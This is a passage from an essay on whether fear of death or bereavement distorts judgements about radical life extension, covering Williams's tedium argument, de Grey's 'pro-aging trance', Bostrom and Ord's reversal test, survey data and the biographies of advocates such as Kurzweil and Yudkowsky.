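In a footnote, Nagel suspected that his own account, based on lost possibilities, leaves out something about the prospect of "permanent nothingness". *My attitude towards death* (2022), another blog essay, describes how that might feel. It distinguishes fearing death from loving life, and describes the writer's strong fear in primary school, which had little to do with missing life's pleasures. The deprivation account justifies minding the loss of a good life, but it does less to justify this kind of dread, which someone could feel just as strongly with only a week of life left to lose.

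### Williams and the tedium of immortality

On the deprivation account, death is bad only for as long as the life it takes away would have been good. Lucretius already doubted that life would be good for ever. He has Nature tell a complaining mortal that she has no new pleasure to invent for him, and that things would stay the same even if he never died. The English philosopher Bernard Williams based an argument on a similar thought in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir and lived for 342 years without growing older. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

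Williams disagreed with Epicurus and thought death a misfortune when it thwarts "categorical" desires, those that do not depend on one's being alive. A woman who wants to die may still want a warm meal while she is alive, but that desire gives her no reason to go on living. A father who wants his daughter to get a good start in life does have such a reason, since he can help her only if he lives. Categorical desires motivate people to go on living, and Williams thought they also make up much of a person's character.

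If Elina lives for ever and her character stays fixed, she will eventually have done everything that someone with that character could care about, and will have no reason to go on. If she instead acquires new categorical desires, she avoids boredom, but it is no longer clear that the person enjoying the later centuries is her, or that this future would satisfy any desire she had when she first drank the elixir. Williams concluded that in either case she has no reason to want endless life.

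Some critics deny that a fixed character must run out of things to enjoy. John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from those that people can repeat. Climbing a mountain to prove that one can may be worth doing only once. Good meals and music stay enjoyable if one spaces them out, and Fischer, as summarised in Against Professional Philosophy (2020), sees no reason why that should ever stop. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to understand how the universe works, a desire that is hard to imagine her exhausting. It also questions whether boredom removes the reason to live, since someone who ran a very effective malaria programme would still have excellent reasons to stay alive even if they found life utterly tedious.

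Other critics accept that people would change but deny that this is a loss. A toddler has good reason to live to adulthood, even though the adult will care about things the toddler cannot imagine. In an early transhumanist version of this reply, published in the magazine Cryonics (1991), a person survives even enormous changes as long as each stage explains and causes the next. Elina is a poor test, on this view, because she never matured and did the same things in the twentieth century as in the seventeenth.

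This deals with the worry that the later person would be someone else. It is less convincing on whether one should now want that person's life, since a man of forty may feel no more attached to a remote successor with none of his interests than to a stranger. The same article blames boredom on "laziness" and promises an infinite process of improvement. Nobody has lived for 300 years, so there was no more evidence for that promise than for Williams's claim that tedium is inevitable. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) similarly concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims.

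A. G. Gorman defends a narrower version of Williams's argument, that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That would be a serious objection to an elixir that nobody could ever stop taking, but Elina stopped taking hers.

### Another year and for ever

Elina's elixir therefore gave her indefinite life extension, not immortality. She decided for herself how long to live, as More demands in his first amendment. Her story is a reason to want the option of dying, but hardly a reason to prefer 80 years of life to 342. *When Death Comes Too Late* (Hauskeller, 2021) presents Williams's argument as one against any radical life extension, because a radically extended life would at some point reach indifference. But someone who has 200 good years before becoming indifferent has gained those years, provided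 they are able to die when the time comes. Someone too frightened to choose death might be stuck in the tedium, so the choice is worth less to a person with a severe fear of death.

Fischer also treats true immortality as impossible and defends what he calls "medical immortality", according to Mortality Matters' *Meaning & Death*, a podcast on his work. Medical immortality would fall far short of living for ever. Suppose medicine ended ageing but left everyone with a one in a thousand chance of dying each year from other causes. Half of all people would be dead within about 693 years, and only about one in 22,000 would live to ten thousand. The argument that *endless* life must become intolerable doesn't apply to these people, because they would all eventually die.

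Most people who want to be alive next year have no view on eternity. They may expect to want another year each time one ends, without ever wanting to live forever. Even Yudkowsky's position doesn't require wanting to live forever. He says that a healthy life of length X is desirable for every X, and someone can believe this of every finite length but doubt that an endless life would be good.

Someone who wants never to die also has a stronger motive to believe in something like uploading than someone who wants to survive this year. A statin and a seat belt can do much to help a person survive the year, but no medicine can keep anyone alive forever.

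Philosophical arguments support the advocates' central point. Death usually harms the person who dies, and a treatment that gave people more healthy years would benefit them, which is a reason to pay for research. The strength of that reason depends on the research's chance of success and on what else the money could do. On the deprivation account, a child who dies of malaria loses far more than a man of 85 who would otherwise have lived another five years, so someone moved by the badness of death could reasonably fund mosquito nets before research into longer life.

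But death being bad is no reason to expect success soon. Yudkowsky treats the physical limits on lifespan as a question for experiment. Bostrom conceded in 2005 that there was little agreement on the timescale or the means, and no consensus that halting ageing was possible even in principle. The missile in his fable works because he wrote the story that way, and even there it misses a deadline. The chief scientist tells the hearing that the work will take 15 to 20 years, or perhaps twelve with more money. The king instead calls for freedom from the dragon "before this decade is out", and the decade ends with the dragon still alive.

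## The counter-charge: acceptance of death is what distorts judgement

In Bostrom's fable, the king's adviser on morality tells the hearing that the finitude of life is a blessing. Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist and a leading campaigner for rejuvenation research, thinks real people say such things to protect themselves. Someone who expects to grow frail and die, and can do nothing about it, will be happier if they decide that ageing is natural or good and stop thinking about it. If scientists then find signs that medicine could treat ageing, this person has a motive to dismiss the findings, because taking them seriously would bring back the dread. On this view, fear of death does distort judgement, but mostly among people who say they have accepted death.

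### The pro-aging trance

De Grey calls this state the "pro-aging trance". In *Combating the Tithonus Error* (2008), he defines it as an impulse to leap to "embarrassingly unjustified conclusions" to put the horror of ageing out of mind. He thinks it was "historically, but not currently, rational". While ageing was untreatable, believing it was for the best spared people years of misery and did little harm. Once treatment becomes possible, the same belief weakens public demand for research, and people die whom that research might have saved.

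In an earlier essay, *Old People Are People Too* (Cato Unbound, 2007), de Grey describes some bad arguments that he blames on the trance. One is the Tithonus error, the assumption that longer lives would mean more years of frailty. He names it after a Trojan in Greek myth whose divine lover obtained eternal life for him but forgot to ask for eternal youth. De Grey answers that frail people die at a high rate, so any treatment that greatly lengthened life would have to keep people healthy. He says that whenever researchers have substantially lengthened animals' lives, the frail period at the end has not grown longer.

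He also accuses bioethicists of refusing to consider whether medicine could defeat ageing because they are sure the result would be undesirable, and of refusing to consider whether defeating ageing would be desirable because they are sure it is impossible. Anyone who reasons this way has examined neither question. Readers can check a bioethicist's published work for this fault without guessing at anyone's fears.

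The charge of ignoring evidence was weaker in 2007 than it is now. De Grey admitted then that most specialists thought ageing far too complex to postpone substantially within the lifetime of anyone alive. He suspected they said so because taxpayers in the trance paid for their research, but a member of the public who believed them was only trusting experts. Han and de Magalhães write in *The ethics case for longevity science* (2026) that recent research shows ageing to be "malleable". Kuruc and Manley write in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging* that the drug rapamycin has lengthened healthy life in every kind of animal researchers have tested it on, including by 25% in mice. Someone can accept this evidence and still doubt that it will lead to longevity escape velocity by 2032, but anyone who still insists that nothing can alter the rate of ageing is ignoring it.

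When critics call the wish for a longer life selfish, de Grey replies that his own motive is mostly humanitarian, and that "Good deeds done for 'invalid' reasons are still good deeds". The same reasoning applies to his opponents' arguments. The claim that longer lives would let dictators rule for centuries is not wrong just because the person making it is frightened.

### Wood on the denial of the Singularity

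David Wood, a British futurist, applies Ernest Becker's theory to people who dismiss the Singularity. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, he says that some enthusiasts exaggerate, or treat a predicted date as certain, and that critics wrongly conclude they can ignore the whole idea. He then argues that at least some critics want to reach that conclusion. In his view, the prospect that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity or make it unimportant causes the same kind of dread as the thought of one's own death. Critics who can see no good outcome want to cry "It's all nonsense", and they welcome arguments that AI is overhyped, that it resembles earlier technologies or that someone could always pull the plug.

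Wood adds that many critics probably want to believe that no machine could match the human mind, because that would leave room for a soul that survives the brain. He concedes that people rarely say this openly, and he offers no survey or experiment as evidence. Hofstadter partly fits the description, since he admitted wanting AI to progress slowly. But he feared that AI would make the human mind seem less deep, and he already believed that a self could in principle run on a machine. Fear of superintelligence also leads many people to campaign against it instead of denying that it is possible.

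Wood warns that winning arguments by emotional appeal is dangerous, and says the case for the Singularity has to stand up rationally. He also has a stake in one route to longer life. In *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026), he argues for funding experiments on rejuvenating mice at LEVF, a foundation where he has a part-time executive post.

### Sour grapes and the reversal test

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call it adaptive preference when people stop wanting what they can't have. A woman who once hoped to live to 150 makes no mistake if she gives up that wish and is content with 85 years. But if she then says that 85 years is the best length for a human life, she is making a claim about the world and needs reasons for it.

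Kuruc and Manley describe a related tendency, just-world bias, in which people look for reasons why whatever seems inevitable is good or necessary. In experiments they cite, people who learned of a random tragedy thought less of the victims' character and played down the tragedy. Kuruc and Manley blame public apathy about ageing on this bias and four other errors, which do not require a hidden fear of death. For example, ageing causes less alarm than a terrorist attack because it is slow and familiar. People also tend to mind harm they cause by intervening more than harm they allow by doing nothing.

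Bostrom and another philosopher, Toby Ord, devised a test for bias of this general kind. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the first group's.

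Applied to lifespan, the test runs as follows:

1. A critic says that it would be bad overall if people stayed healthy for ten years longer.
2. We ask her whether it would be good overall if they stayed healthy for ten years less.
3. If she says that this would be bad too, she is claiming that the present healthy lifespan is better than one somewhat longer or shorter.
4. Very few of the possible lifespans can have this property, so she should explain why the present one does.
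5. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord's example is the US President's Council on Bioethics. Its report *Beyond Therapy* suggested problems with much longer lives, but said that the council would not favour shorter ones. It also denied that the present average was ideal, and did not discuss the question further.

A critic might answer the challenge by saying that evolution has already found the best lifespan, but this is weak because evolution favours reproduction, not a good life. She would do better to point to the disruption a change would cause, since pensions and careers depend on how long people live. Bostrom and Ord have a second test that takes such disruption into account. Suppose that pollution is about to shorten healthy lives by ten years, and that a drug which slows ageing would exactly make up for it. Most people would want everyone to take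 the drug. Years later the pollution clears, and people can expect to gain ten years. Anyone who thinks they should not take up heavy smoking to prevent this gain is accepting the longer lifespan along with the disruption it brings. That is a strong reason to favour the drug even if there had never been any pollution.

The reversal test has less force when applied to indefinite life extension. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. A critic can consistently hold that living 100 years would be better than living 80 and that living 1,000 would be worse. Julian Savulescu, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes a survey of 198 Britons whose answers followed this pattern. They preferred a world of 2 million people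 living 100 years to one of 64 million living 75 years, by 69% to 31%, but their preference for longer lives over more lives began to reverse at 150 years. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed one way of answering it.

A critic who fails the test has probably reasoned badly about lifespan, but this doesn't show that fear of death is to blame, since the electricity customers had the same bias about power cuts.

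### Schloendorn's experiment

John Schloendorn, a transhumanist, was baffled that so few people wanted to defeat ageing. In *Negative Data from the Psychological Frontline*, Schloendorn (2005) tried to find out whether fear was the cause. He started from terror management theory, which holds that people contain their fear of death by defending their worldview. He reasoned that an appeal to defeat death also reminds readers that they will die. They might then push the problem out of mind, cling to accepted ideas and think worse of the person making the appeal. He called this "Terror Mismanagement Theory" and said it was a hypothesis at most.

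He posted an online questionnaire with a deliberately vague title on two websites that recruit participants for psychology experiments. In about six months he received 225 submissions, mostly from psychology students, and discarded one that contained no meaningful answers. After the participants answered some questions about self-esteem, he randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

| Group | People | Questions before the appeal |
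|---|---|---|
| Death | 69 | Three, including one about their closest encounter with death |
| Positive | 60 | Twelve, about happiness, achievements, changes of mind and science |
| None | 95 | None |

Everyone then imagined being a wealthy person who wanted to support a good cause, and read a letter asking for money to defeat ageing. They used five-point scales to rate how much they agreed with its goals, how likely they were to support the writer and how much they would give. Schloendorn added up the three ratings.

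The preliminary questions had no significant effect on the total. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those Schloendorn found more than 30% of the time. The lowest possible total was by far the most common, and men scored slightly higher than women (6.33 against 5.67 on average). Schloendorn also tried to reproduce a standard terror management experiment as a check on his method, but the answers within each group varied too much for the difference between groups to be significant. He suspected the internet was unsuitable for such experiments.

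The failed check makes the main result hard to interpret. If his method could not detect an effect that other researchers had reported, it might also have missed the one he was looking for. The groups were also fairly small. A comparison of 69 people with 95 would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation nearly nine times in ten, but a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation only about one time in four. Many participants gave the lowest score, which a reminder of death could not have lowered. If Schloendorn's theory is right, the letter itself reminds everyone of death, including the group that answered no preliminary questions. All three groups might then have rejected it for the same reason, and comparing them would not reveal this.

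The experiment therefore doesn't refute Terror Mismanagement Theory, much less support it. It is modest evidence that a few questions about death or the joys of life don't greatly change how people respond to such an appeal online. Other researchers later studied this matter with different methods.

Schloendorn's discussion of the sex difference suggests that the theory could explain almost any result. He was not surprised that women supported defeating ageing less than men did, because he already knew that most supporters were men. But studies had found that women in Western countries felt worse about ageing than men did, which taken alone would predict more support from women. He suggested that their greater concern might instead cause more "irrational coping". He also offered a simpler explanation, that participants expected a longer life to bring a longer period of frailty.

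### Other reasons to say no

Surveys give the frailty explanation considerable support. The review *Bridging expectations and science* reports a study in which 65.3% of participants preferred to live only to 85 without a guarantee of good health. With a guarantee of lasting physical and mental health, 79.7% wanted to live beyond 120. De Grey could say that the guarantee corrected their Tithonus error. But if one sentence about health can change so many answers, most of these people held an ordinary belief about what medicine would do to them, and "trance" is the wrong word.

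In *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, McKeever (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 US adults, 64% of whom would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline. About two-thirds worried that only the extremely wealthy would get life-extending treatments. Among those who thought lives beyond 150 would not benefit society, the top worries were overpopulation and economic strain. As de Grey would expect, only 9% saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat. But 61% would stop their own biological ageing at a chosen year if they could, so most have not persuaded themselves that old age is desirable.

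Similar worries appeared in Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, a 2013 survey in which 56% of US adults said they would not want treatments that let them live to at least 120. Two-thirds thought longer lives would strain natural resources, and 58% called the treatments "fundamentally unnatural". Religious belief may contribute, because someone who expects heaven has less to gain from another forty years on earth. However, Pew Research Center (2013) noted that no US religious group had issued an official statement on radical life extension, so believers who objected were not following a formal ruling.

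The survey result that best fits de Grey's theory comes from Singapore. For *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (2026), Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues asked 2,003 adults how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. About 65% chose a lifespan between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120. Fear of frailty can't easily explain this. The researchers suggest culture might, since earlier studies found that people in East Asia wanted shorter lives than Westerners.

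The researchers also asked people about taking diabetes drugs such as metformin to improve their health. Willingness depended mainly on whether people thought the drugs would work, and it fell if they saw health risks or ethical problems. It was unrelated to how long they wanted to live. People seem to have judged the drugs as they would any other medicine, but the questionnaire left out that the drugs might lengthen life, so people who were at peace with death weren't given that reason to refuse them.

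Some opponents have developed arguments for their position. MacLean (2024) holds that a life's value depends on what gives it meaning, so most people who reach a reasonable age would gain no value by living longer. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* proposes that a person might decline life-extending treatment out of love for others, to avoid a crowded world that has to restrict births. There are also grounds for distrusting the evidence. Wohns (2025), in *Should Aging Be Treated?*, accepts anti-ageing work as a legitimate part of medicine but recalls the long, often disreputable history of selling youth to frightened people. Someone who knows that history could doubt the next announcement without being especially afraid of death.

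### One theory and two diagnoses

The philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden agrees with de Grey that acceptance of death holds back research, but he doubts that it conceals terror. In *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*, he recalls assuming that people who accepted death were pretending, until they kept insisting they were not. In *As a society, we're not death phobic, we're death complacent*, he cites a survey in which only 32% of Americans said they were afraid or very afraid of dying, fewer than said so of sharks. Linden concludes that people fear death too little to do anything about it. Surveys can't settle his disagreement with de Grey, because people who had successfully buried their fear would also report little of it.

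Measuring people's fear of death does not identify supporters much better. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* reports a weak correlation (0.21) between fear of death and openness to being preserved, and notes that a major US survey did not find fear to be a significant motive.

In Pew's survey, 39% of the people who wanted life-extending treatment expected the average American to live to at least 120 by 2050, compared with 16% of those who did not. Critics can attribute the higher figure to wishful thinking, and de Grey can attribute the lower one to sour grapes. People may also be more inclined to want a treatment if they think it is likely.

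Ernest Becker's theory doesn't help to choose between these readings. *Longevity* (Floyd, 2012), an essay for the Ernest Becker Foundation, says that the clamour for longer life "confirms Becker's insights", because extra decades cannot console a creature that knows it will die. Wood uses the same theory to explain why people resist the Singularity. If a man signs a cryonics contract, a follower of Becker can say that he is denying death. If his wife refuses to sign because she thinks death is natural, the follower can say that she is denying how terrible it is. Because the theory explains both decisions equally well, it can't show which of them misjudges the evidence.

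## Bereavement in the lives of the advocates

Ernest Becker's theory fits whatever a person believes about death, but dates can disprove the narrower claim that a particular loss gave an advocate his beliefs. If a man was already predicting the end of death when his brother died, he didn't get the idea from that loss.

Checking whether the loss or the belief came first can rule out the loss as the belief's origin, but it can't show that an earlier loss produced the belief. A loss can also make people surer of what they already thought, put them in a hurry, send them into different jobs, or raise their estimate of the chance of success, which is a mistake if they have no new evidence.

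### Kurzweil's father

Kurzweil took up computers ten years before his father died. Adam Becker tells the story in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever*. In 1960, at 12, Kurzweil built a "computer-like device" for a school science fair, and he later programmed IBM mainframes with help from an uncle at Bell Labs. His father Fredric, a conductor who had fled Austria in 1938, told Kurzweil he would one day use computers to make music. Fredric died of a heart attack in 1970, the year his son graduated from MIT. While mourning him, Kurzweil began to think about how an engineer might bring back the dead.

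His argument for exponential progress came later and, according to Scientific American, grew out of a study of innovation he did in the 1980s. His first book on the subject appeared in 1990. So he already loved computers before the loss, but his forecasts and his hope of defeating death came after it, as critics would expect if grief gave him his aim.

Kurzweil has explained his interest in the future in two ways. Adam Becker reports that Kurzweil regards his father's death as the original impetus. But in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he said "I wasn't inherently a futurist" and that he started forecasting to time his products. He built machines that read printed text in the 1970s because the task needed little computing power, and he left speech recognition until the 1980s, when computers were faster. Both explanations may be true, if his father's death gave him the goal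 and he learned the method through his business. In that case grief doesn't explain the exponential curves, since anyone planning a speech recognition company would have wanted them.

Both explanations also date from decades after the events. Kurzweil credits *Transcendent Man* with helping him realise how momentous his father's death was. He was about 60 by then, and Ptolemy had followed him for two years to make a film whose emotional centre was his love for his father. The film may have helped him understand his life better or led him to oversimplify it. Letters or notebooks from the early 1970s would be better evidence.

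His own health may also have influenced him. He told Fridman that an infection he caught in Mexico about forty years earlier had damaged his pancreas and left him with an unusual form of diabetes. That was in the early 1980s, close to the time of his study of innovation. Diabetes raises the risk of heart disease, which had killed his father, so he had good reason to worry about himself. When Fridman asked whether he was afraid of his own mortality, he said yes, then returned to longevity escape velocity. Grief and fear could both have contributed, and the order of events isn't enough to distinguish their effects.

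Kurzweil's grief is easier to see in his plan to recreate his father, Fredric. He kept 50 boxes of Fredric's letters, music, bills and other papers. He expects a future AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and with memories that tiny robots will read from the brains of people who knew Fredric. He concedes that someone could argue the result wouldn't be his father, but he thinks it would be "more like my father than my father would be" if Fredric had lived.

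Kurzweil suggested to Fridman that people who remember Fredric could judge the copy by whether it seems like him. He admitted that their memories are imperfect, but said that loved ones are "the key determinant" of whether such a re-creation works. That standard would be reasonable for a memorial, but a copy could meet it while lacking nearly everything Fredric never wrote down or told anyone. Someone who badly misses his father has a motive to overlook the difference. Kurzweil's choice of this standard is better evidence that grief affects his judgement than the mere fact that his father died young. But it is evidence about what he would accept as his father's return, and only weak evidence about whether he misjudges the pace of medicine.

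He sometimes claims less for the idea. He said that his wife would also like her father back, and that people who miss the dead would love to get something back "even if it isn't perfect".

*Artificial: A Love Story* (2023), a graphic memoir by Ray Kurzweil's daughter Amy, a cartoonist, describes an early version of his planned re-creation of his father, Fredric. The family turned Fredric's papers into a chatbot that answered questions with passages he had written. Fredric died before Amy was born, and she used the chatbot to get to know him. Her interest in his papers did not depend on expecting him to come back.

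### Yudkowsky's brother

Yudkowsky's younger brother Yehuda died in November 2004. In an essay written afterwards, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes at length, Yudkowsky wrote that Yehuda "was absolutely annihilated at the age of nineteen" and that his own anger "burns to tear apart the way-things-are". From this essay alone, a reader might conclude that grief had turned Yudkowsky against death.

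The dates rule that out. According to EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he was born on 11 September 1979, so he was 25 when his brother died. Carlsmith also quotes a piece Yudkowsky wrote at 17, in which he says "I have had it with mortality" and complains of 150,000 deaths a day. In July 2001, in *Re: life extension advocacy plans*, Yudkowsky told a transhumanist mailing list that anyone under forty had "a cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age. That December, in *Re: Thoughts on death*, he discussed his intention to keep all four of his grandparents alive. He signed the message as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had co-founded. A month later he published *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), on questions such as whether eternal life would be boring.

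By May 2004 the Singularity Institute had an executive director, an advocacy director and a fundraising campaign. That month's issue of its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), also carried an update on its AI project and a Q&A with Yudkowsky. He had therefore chosen his work and publicly committed himself to the Singularity years before his brother died.

Even his main statistic, 150,000 deaths a day, stayed the same across the text he wrote at 17, the message of December 2001 and the essay about Yehuda. In a passage of that essay quoted by jefftk (2012), in *Not Very Anti-Death*, he converts it to 1.8 lives a second and says that the essay "took twenty thousand lives to write", or about three hours. The loss may well have intensified his anger, but he was already angry at 17.

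The same passage suggests why someone in his position might cling to hope. He wonders how atheists who don't expect technology to end death can bear to live in the world, and asks what it must be like to see it as it is "and think that it will never change". If the hope of defeating death makes other people's deaths bearable, giving it up would be very painful.

But Yudkowsky's estimate of success fell after 2004, when it should have risen if grief had led him into wishful thinking. He told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he couldn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long. He saw "roughly zero hope" that the world would adopt his preferred arrangement, a well-paid research project on an island that kept its work from spreading. In 2025 he co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent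 AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, a belief that offers little comfort.

His own account of his early optimism, in *Raised in Technophilia*, doesn't involve a death. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, a book by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He learned from it to associate science with hope, and warnings about technology with ignorance. In 1997 or 1998, during an argument about molecular nanotechnology, he noticed for the first time that a technology might wipe out humanity. He told himself that he must have been too attached to the benefits he expected. But he kept his plan to develop AI as fast as possible and found a new reason for it, that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology.

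By his own account, this was motivated reasoning, because he kept the plan after giving up the beliefs behind it. It happened at least six years before Yehuda died. He recalls being so aware of his own mortality that he was reluctant to learn to drive, yet he treated humanity's future as if it could not be lost. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he writes that he had once believed human extinction "was not allowed", and he traces his folly to that belief. He was apparently misled by his attachment to the future of the species. A critic could cite this episode as an example of distorted judgement, but it is weak evidence that grief or fear for his own life was the cause.

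Carlsmith points to another formative experience, Yudkowsky's loss of religious faith. Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and stopped believing, which he has said broke his "core emotional trust" in the sanity of the people around him. Carlsmith thinks that society's attitude to death, including its lack of interest in cryonics and anti-ageing research, caused a similar loss of trust for many people in the rationalist movement that Yudkowsky helped to start. On this account, their opinion of death came first and shaped how they saw other people.

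Fear of losing someone may still have played a part before 2004. In the July 2001 message, Yudkowsky said that his worry was whether his grandparents would live to see the Singularity. Max (2001), who was not Max More, replied in the same discussion with fears about grandparents in their seventies and parents in their forties and fifties, all still alive. The order-of-events test cannot exclude such fear, because dread of a future death, unlike a death itself, may have no clear beginning that a biographer can date.

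### When the loss came first

More's history fits the critics' theory better. In December 2001 he wrote to a member of the same mailing list whose mother had just died (More, 2001, *Re: Thoughts on death*). He said that his own father had died when he was eleven, and that this "may have helped" him to realise early on that ageing and death were unnecessary and a pointless waste. He added that he had no real idea when people would conquer death, "but we will".

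More lost his father before he became a transhumanist, and he himself suggests a connection. His certainty about the outcome also went well beyond the evidence available in 2001. But nobody recorded what he thought about death at the age of ten, so there is no earlier belief to compare with the later one. He might have become a transhumanist without the loss, as many others did.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also lost his father before he worked on AI. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father died in 2006 after a long illness. Amodei was then a graduate student in theoretical physics at Princeton, and the death prompted him to turn to biology. He said that within about four years of the death, a medical advance made the disease, which had been roughly 50% fatal, about 95% curable.

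The clearest effect was on his choice of work. The experience may also have taught him that people can die because research is delayed by a few years, which is true, and which a person can learn from grief without reasoning badly. It is weaker support for general optimism, including his later forecasts that AI will greatly speed up progress against disease, because his father's illness became curable unusually fast. Someone whose father died of motor neurone disease in 2006 would have seen much less progress by 2010 and might have drawn the opposite lesson.

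The idea that bereaved children should bring back their parents is older than computers. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. Each generation owed its life to its parents, and he thought it shameful to enjoy progress that the dead had worked for and could not share. People would have to learn to control nature, gather the scattered particles of their ancestors' bodies and settle other planets to make room for them. Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian and believed that this work would carry out God's will. Kurzweil's plan to recover DNA from his father's grave resembles one small part of Fedorov's project.

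A death also preceded Fedorov's idea. An uncle who had paid for his education died in 1851, and Fedorov later dated his central thought to the autumn of that year. But his doctrine, which would reunite all sons with their fathers, could just as easily have come from his childhood. He was the illegitimate son of a prince and did not bear his father's name, and he remembered his shock on learning that some people were not kin to each other. Fear for his own life seems the least likely motive, since he lived with extreme frugality and condemned the idea of the living becoming immortal while the dead stayed dead.

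### Advocates who lost no one, and mourners who wanted something else

In his children's book *Death is Wrong*, the transhumanist Gennady Stolyarov recalls asking his mother what happens to people when they grow up. She said they go to school, then to university, then work and marry. He kept asking "And then?" until she said that they die. Three of his eight great-grandparents were still alive at the time. He learned about death from a conversation, as most children probably do in some form.

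Bryan Johnson's account of himself does not begin with a death either. In the Netflix documentary *Don't Die*, released in January 2025, he describes a Mormon upbringing and years of depression and suicidal thoughts while he built the payments company that made him rich. He later left the church, and his marriage ended. His father was alive when Johnson began his anti-ageing regimen, and in 2023 received some of Johnson's blood plasma as an experimental treatment. Johnson may value his life more because he once wanted to die. He also gave up a religion that had promised him eternal life, as Yudkowsky had given up Judaism, and a critic could explain such visions by a loss of faith as plausibly as by the death of a parent.

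Other people in computing have lost loved ones without concluding that technology should abolish death. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, lost one wife to ovarian cancer in 1994 and another to pancreatic cancer in 2018. He expects AI to greatly improve medicine, but in 2025 he told CNN that living forever would be "a big mistake" and asked whether people wanted a world run by 200-year-old white men.

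Hofstadter is an even closer comparison with Kurzweil. His wife Carol died of a brain tumour in 1993, when their children were five and two. He already viewed the self as a pattern, which gave him a basis for hoping that a computer might one day recreate her. Instead, he wrote in *I Am a Strange Loop* that a "soul-shard" of her lived on in his brain. Grief seems to have influenced what he believed about survival, but it did not lead him to Kurzweil's plan.

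Paul Buchheit, the software engineer who created Gmail, was 27 when his brother Steve died of pancreatic cancer at 33. In *The Gift*, Buchheit (2012) recalls that he had always understood death intellectually but now felt it "at a visceral level". He worried that he might have a tumour too, which led him to ask what he would do with only six years left. Although the loss made him afraid for himself, his question was about how to live, not how to avoid dying.

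### Why the life stories prove little

Nearly everyone who lives long enough loses a parent, so a biographer who looks for a bereavement will usually find one. Early losses are less common, but still common enough to appear in many biographies. If one man in ten loses his father before he is 25, and such losses have no effect on what people believe about technology, about ten of 100 prominent male advocates will still have lost their fathers by that age.

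Bereaved futurists will attract more than their share of attention. An inventor who wants to rebuild his dead father is an obvious subject for a profile, and editors have less use for one whose parents are both well and who got his ideas from books. Readers who know futurists mainly through profiles will overestimate how many are bereaved.

Advocates also choose which stories to tell. In his message of December 2001, Yudkowsky explained that he had mentioned his grandparents to remind two bereaved members of the list that the fight went on for the living. He thought he could do this best by talking about people to whom he had "a specific emotional attachment, not by citing statistics". When Amodei objected to being called a doomer, he told Kantrowitz about his father to show that he understands what AI could do for the sick. Both may be entirely sincere, but someone who chooses a story because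 it will move an audience is not listing all the causes of his beliefs.

To find out whether bereavement matters, a researcher would need to compare advocates with non-advocates of similar age, sex, education, occupation and religious upbringing. If 15 of 100 advocates had lost their fathers before the age of 25, compared with 10 of 100 similar engineers who had no interest in defeating death, the difference could easily be due to chance. If a much larger study confirmed the difference, and the loss was the cause, only five or six of the 15 would owe their advocacy to it, nobody could tell which ones, and the other 85 would have become advocates without such a loss.

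A better study would record people's beliefs before they are bereaved. A researcher could survey several thousand computer science students every year on how much they want a much longer life, how likely they think medicine is to defeat ageing, and when they expect it to happen. Each year some of them would lose a parent or sibling, and the researcher could compare the change in their answers with the change in their classmates' answers over the same period. This would make cause and effect easier to separate than in questionnaires about fear, where a belief in life extension might itself have made a student more afraid of dying, because a student's beliefs are very unlikely to cause a relative's death.

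The survey should also include a forecast that has nothing to do with survival, such as when fusion power will be cheap. If the bereaved students wanted longer lives more than before but did not change their forecasts, the loss would have given them a motive without distorting their judgement. If they predicted an earlier defeat of ageing but did not change their forecast for fusion power, and had learned nothing new about medicine, this would be good evidence that grief had affected their judgement.

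## Experiments on death reminders and support for life extension

Researchers can randomly assign some students to spend a few minutes writing about their own deaths, though they can't randomly assign experiences such as losing a parent. If those students then support life extension more than their classmates do, thinking about death probably caused the difference, because chance alone determined who was in each group. Terror management researchers have run hundreds of experiments with this design since the late 1980s, a handful of them on indefinite life extension.

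### How a death-reminder experiment works

Mortality salience is the psychologists' term for the condition of people who have just received a reminder of their own death. A standard experiment has four steps:

1. One group writes about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses in them, and about what they think will happen to them as they die and once they are dead.
2. A control group answers matching questions about something else, often dental pain or watching television.
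3. Both groups spend several minutes on an unrelated task, such as a mood questionnaire.
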